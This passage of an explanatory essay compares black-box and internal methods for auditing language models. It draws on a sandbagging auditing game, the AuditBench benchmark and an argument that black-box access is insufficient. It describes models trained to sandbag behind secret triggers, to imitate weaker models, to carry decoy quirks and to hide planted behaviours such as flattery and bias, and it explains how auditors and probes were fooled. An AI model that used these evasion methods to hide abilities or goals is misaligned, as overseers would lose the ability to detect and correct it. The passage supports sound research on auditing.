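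The UK AI Security Institute's game was about sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly to conceal an ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless a secret trigger was present, and the other three were harmless. The red team also gave some of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the blue team of auditors.

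In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal values. They classified one of the five models correctly, while random guessing would have got two or three right on average. They flagged all three harmless models and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers.

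Cedar's red team had trained it to imitate a weaker model, so its wrong answers looked like genuine mistakes. On inputs without the trigger, a black-box tester had little to notice. The auditors made the opposite error with Yew, one of the harmless models. Yew was a copy of a small model that the blue team knew to be harmless, with extra layers that, like the turnstile's hidden coin counter, had no effect on the outputs. But the layers made Yew look like a larger model, so the auditors expected it to be more capable and put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%.

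In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer raised its scores sharply on several tests, which convinced the team that it had been sandbagging. They also cleared one harmless model, but they lost confidence in their earlier, correct verdict on the second sandbagger, so they ended with only two correct verdicts out of five, up from one. They had run out of time to train the second sandbagger on the task where it underperformed. Taylor and colleagues later found that training it on one correct answer would have raised its score on that task by 35 percentage points.

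Training removed the sandbagging from both models but was less reliable as a way to detect it. One harmless model improved by ten points on difficult science questions, and so did the trusted reference model on a set of reasoning problems. An improvement therefore doesn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

Black-box methods did much better in an earlier trial game, in which the red team made only a token effort. In 40 person-hours, the blue team identified one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. How well questioning works seems to depend heavily on how hard someone has tried to defeat it.

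### AuditBench

These games involved few models and few auditors. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison on a larger scale by using an auditor agent instead of people. Its 56 models are copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. Each model learned its behaviour either from example conversations or from documents describing the behaviour, and was then trained in one of two ways not to confess.

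The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses per investigation. An investigation succeeded if a judge decided that any guess was right. The table shows some results across all 56 models.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
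| None | Outputs only | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri transcripts | Outputs only | 30.9% |
| Unusual prompt formats, used one prompt at a time | Outputs only | 34.5–35.0% |
| Batches of prompts that supply the start of a reply | Outputs only | 51.6% |
| Batches of prompts for the user's side of the conversation | Outputs only | 53.2% |
| Batches of plain text to continue | Outputs only | 58.0% |
| Changing internal values to encourage honesty | Internal | 22.3% |

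The three best tools used a second language model to write many different prompts at once. The same formats worked no better than chat when the agent had to write each prompt itself, partly because the agent often didn't use them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never tried it. Much of the gain therefore came from making the agent search more widely.

The success of the five internal tools depended on how the model had been trained. Among models with the weaker training against confessing, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on those that had learned their behaviour from documents, and made almost no difference on those that had learned it from conversations. On both groups with the stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered the rate by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points. The four groups are equal in size, so the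 internal tools did about as well on average as chat alone.

In one group of models, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. It found the bias in 14 runs with the best internal tool, which describes internal values in words, and in 15 with each of the two best black-box tools. But none of the internal tools helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the agent made this model write the user's side of conversations, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the training method.

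The black-box tools worked much less well on the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger protection. On these models, no tool of either kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points. The largest gains came on models trained on documents, whose training closely resembled continuing plain text. A tester who doesn't know how a model acquired its behaviour can't assume that the same tool will work.

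"Outputs only" access also varies widely. Many providers don't let users write the start of a model's reply or send text outside the chat format, so an ordinary customer may have only the 35.5% option.

### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, argues that auditors with a model's weights can search for failures more effectively, study the values it computes internally and retrain it to reveal hidden abilities. It also calls for access to training data, code and documentation, which can suggest where to look. Auditors, it argues, should state what access they had so that readers can interpret the results.

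The sandbagging game supports the argument about retraining, because retraining exposed Cedar. The game with the hidden objective supports the case for access to weights and training data together. The theory of black-box testing supports the broader claim that questioning isn't enough, because a good enough trigger can go undetected through any practical number of queries.

*AuditBench* supports the claim that well-designed questioning can find more planted behaviours than current internal tools, but it doesn't show that an auditor is better off without the weights. An auditor who has them can still ask every black-box question, so the extra access can only do harm by wasting the auditor's time or misleading them. Models altered to be more honest often misled the auditing agent by admitting to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its limited budget investigating those faults. The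 results might change with a more capable agent, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrowly planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge during ordinary training.

On this evidence, Casper and colleagues are right that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit, but internal access hasn't yet been enough either. In the sandbagging game, probes for deception gave consistently high scores on Cedar. But the double negatives also raised the scores in a harmless model, and the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on the correct result. For the other sandbagger, the probe at the network's final layer didn't work at all. The auditors discovered this when they told the model to underperform and the probe's score didn't rise. In *AuditBench*, one internal tool showed features related to programming competitions in a model that cheated on impossible coding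 problems, but the agent failed to work out what the features meant.

Srivastava gives a formula for how many samples a tester needs to estimate the risk in use with a probe that detects when the trigger is on. If the probe's sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.8, about 61,700 samples are enough to get within five percentage points with 95% confidence. However, this tester can sample the inputs the system receives in use, which the black-box testers in the lower bounds could not. By a standard bound for averages, a black-box tester who had those inputs and could score the answers would need only 738 samples, so in this case access to the inputs helps more than access to the system's internals.
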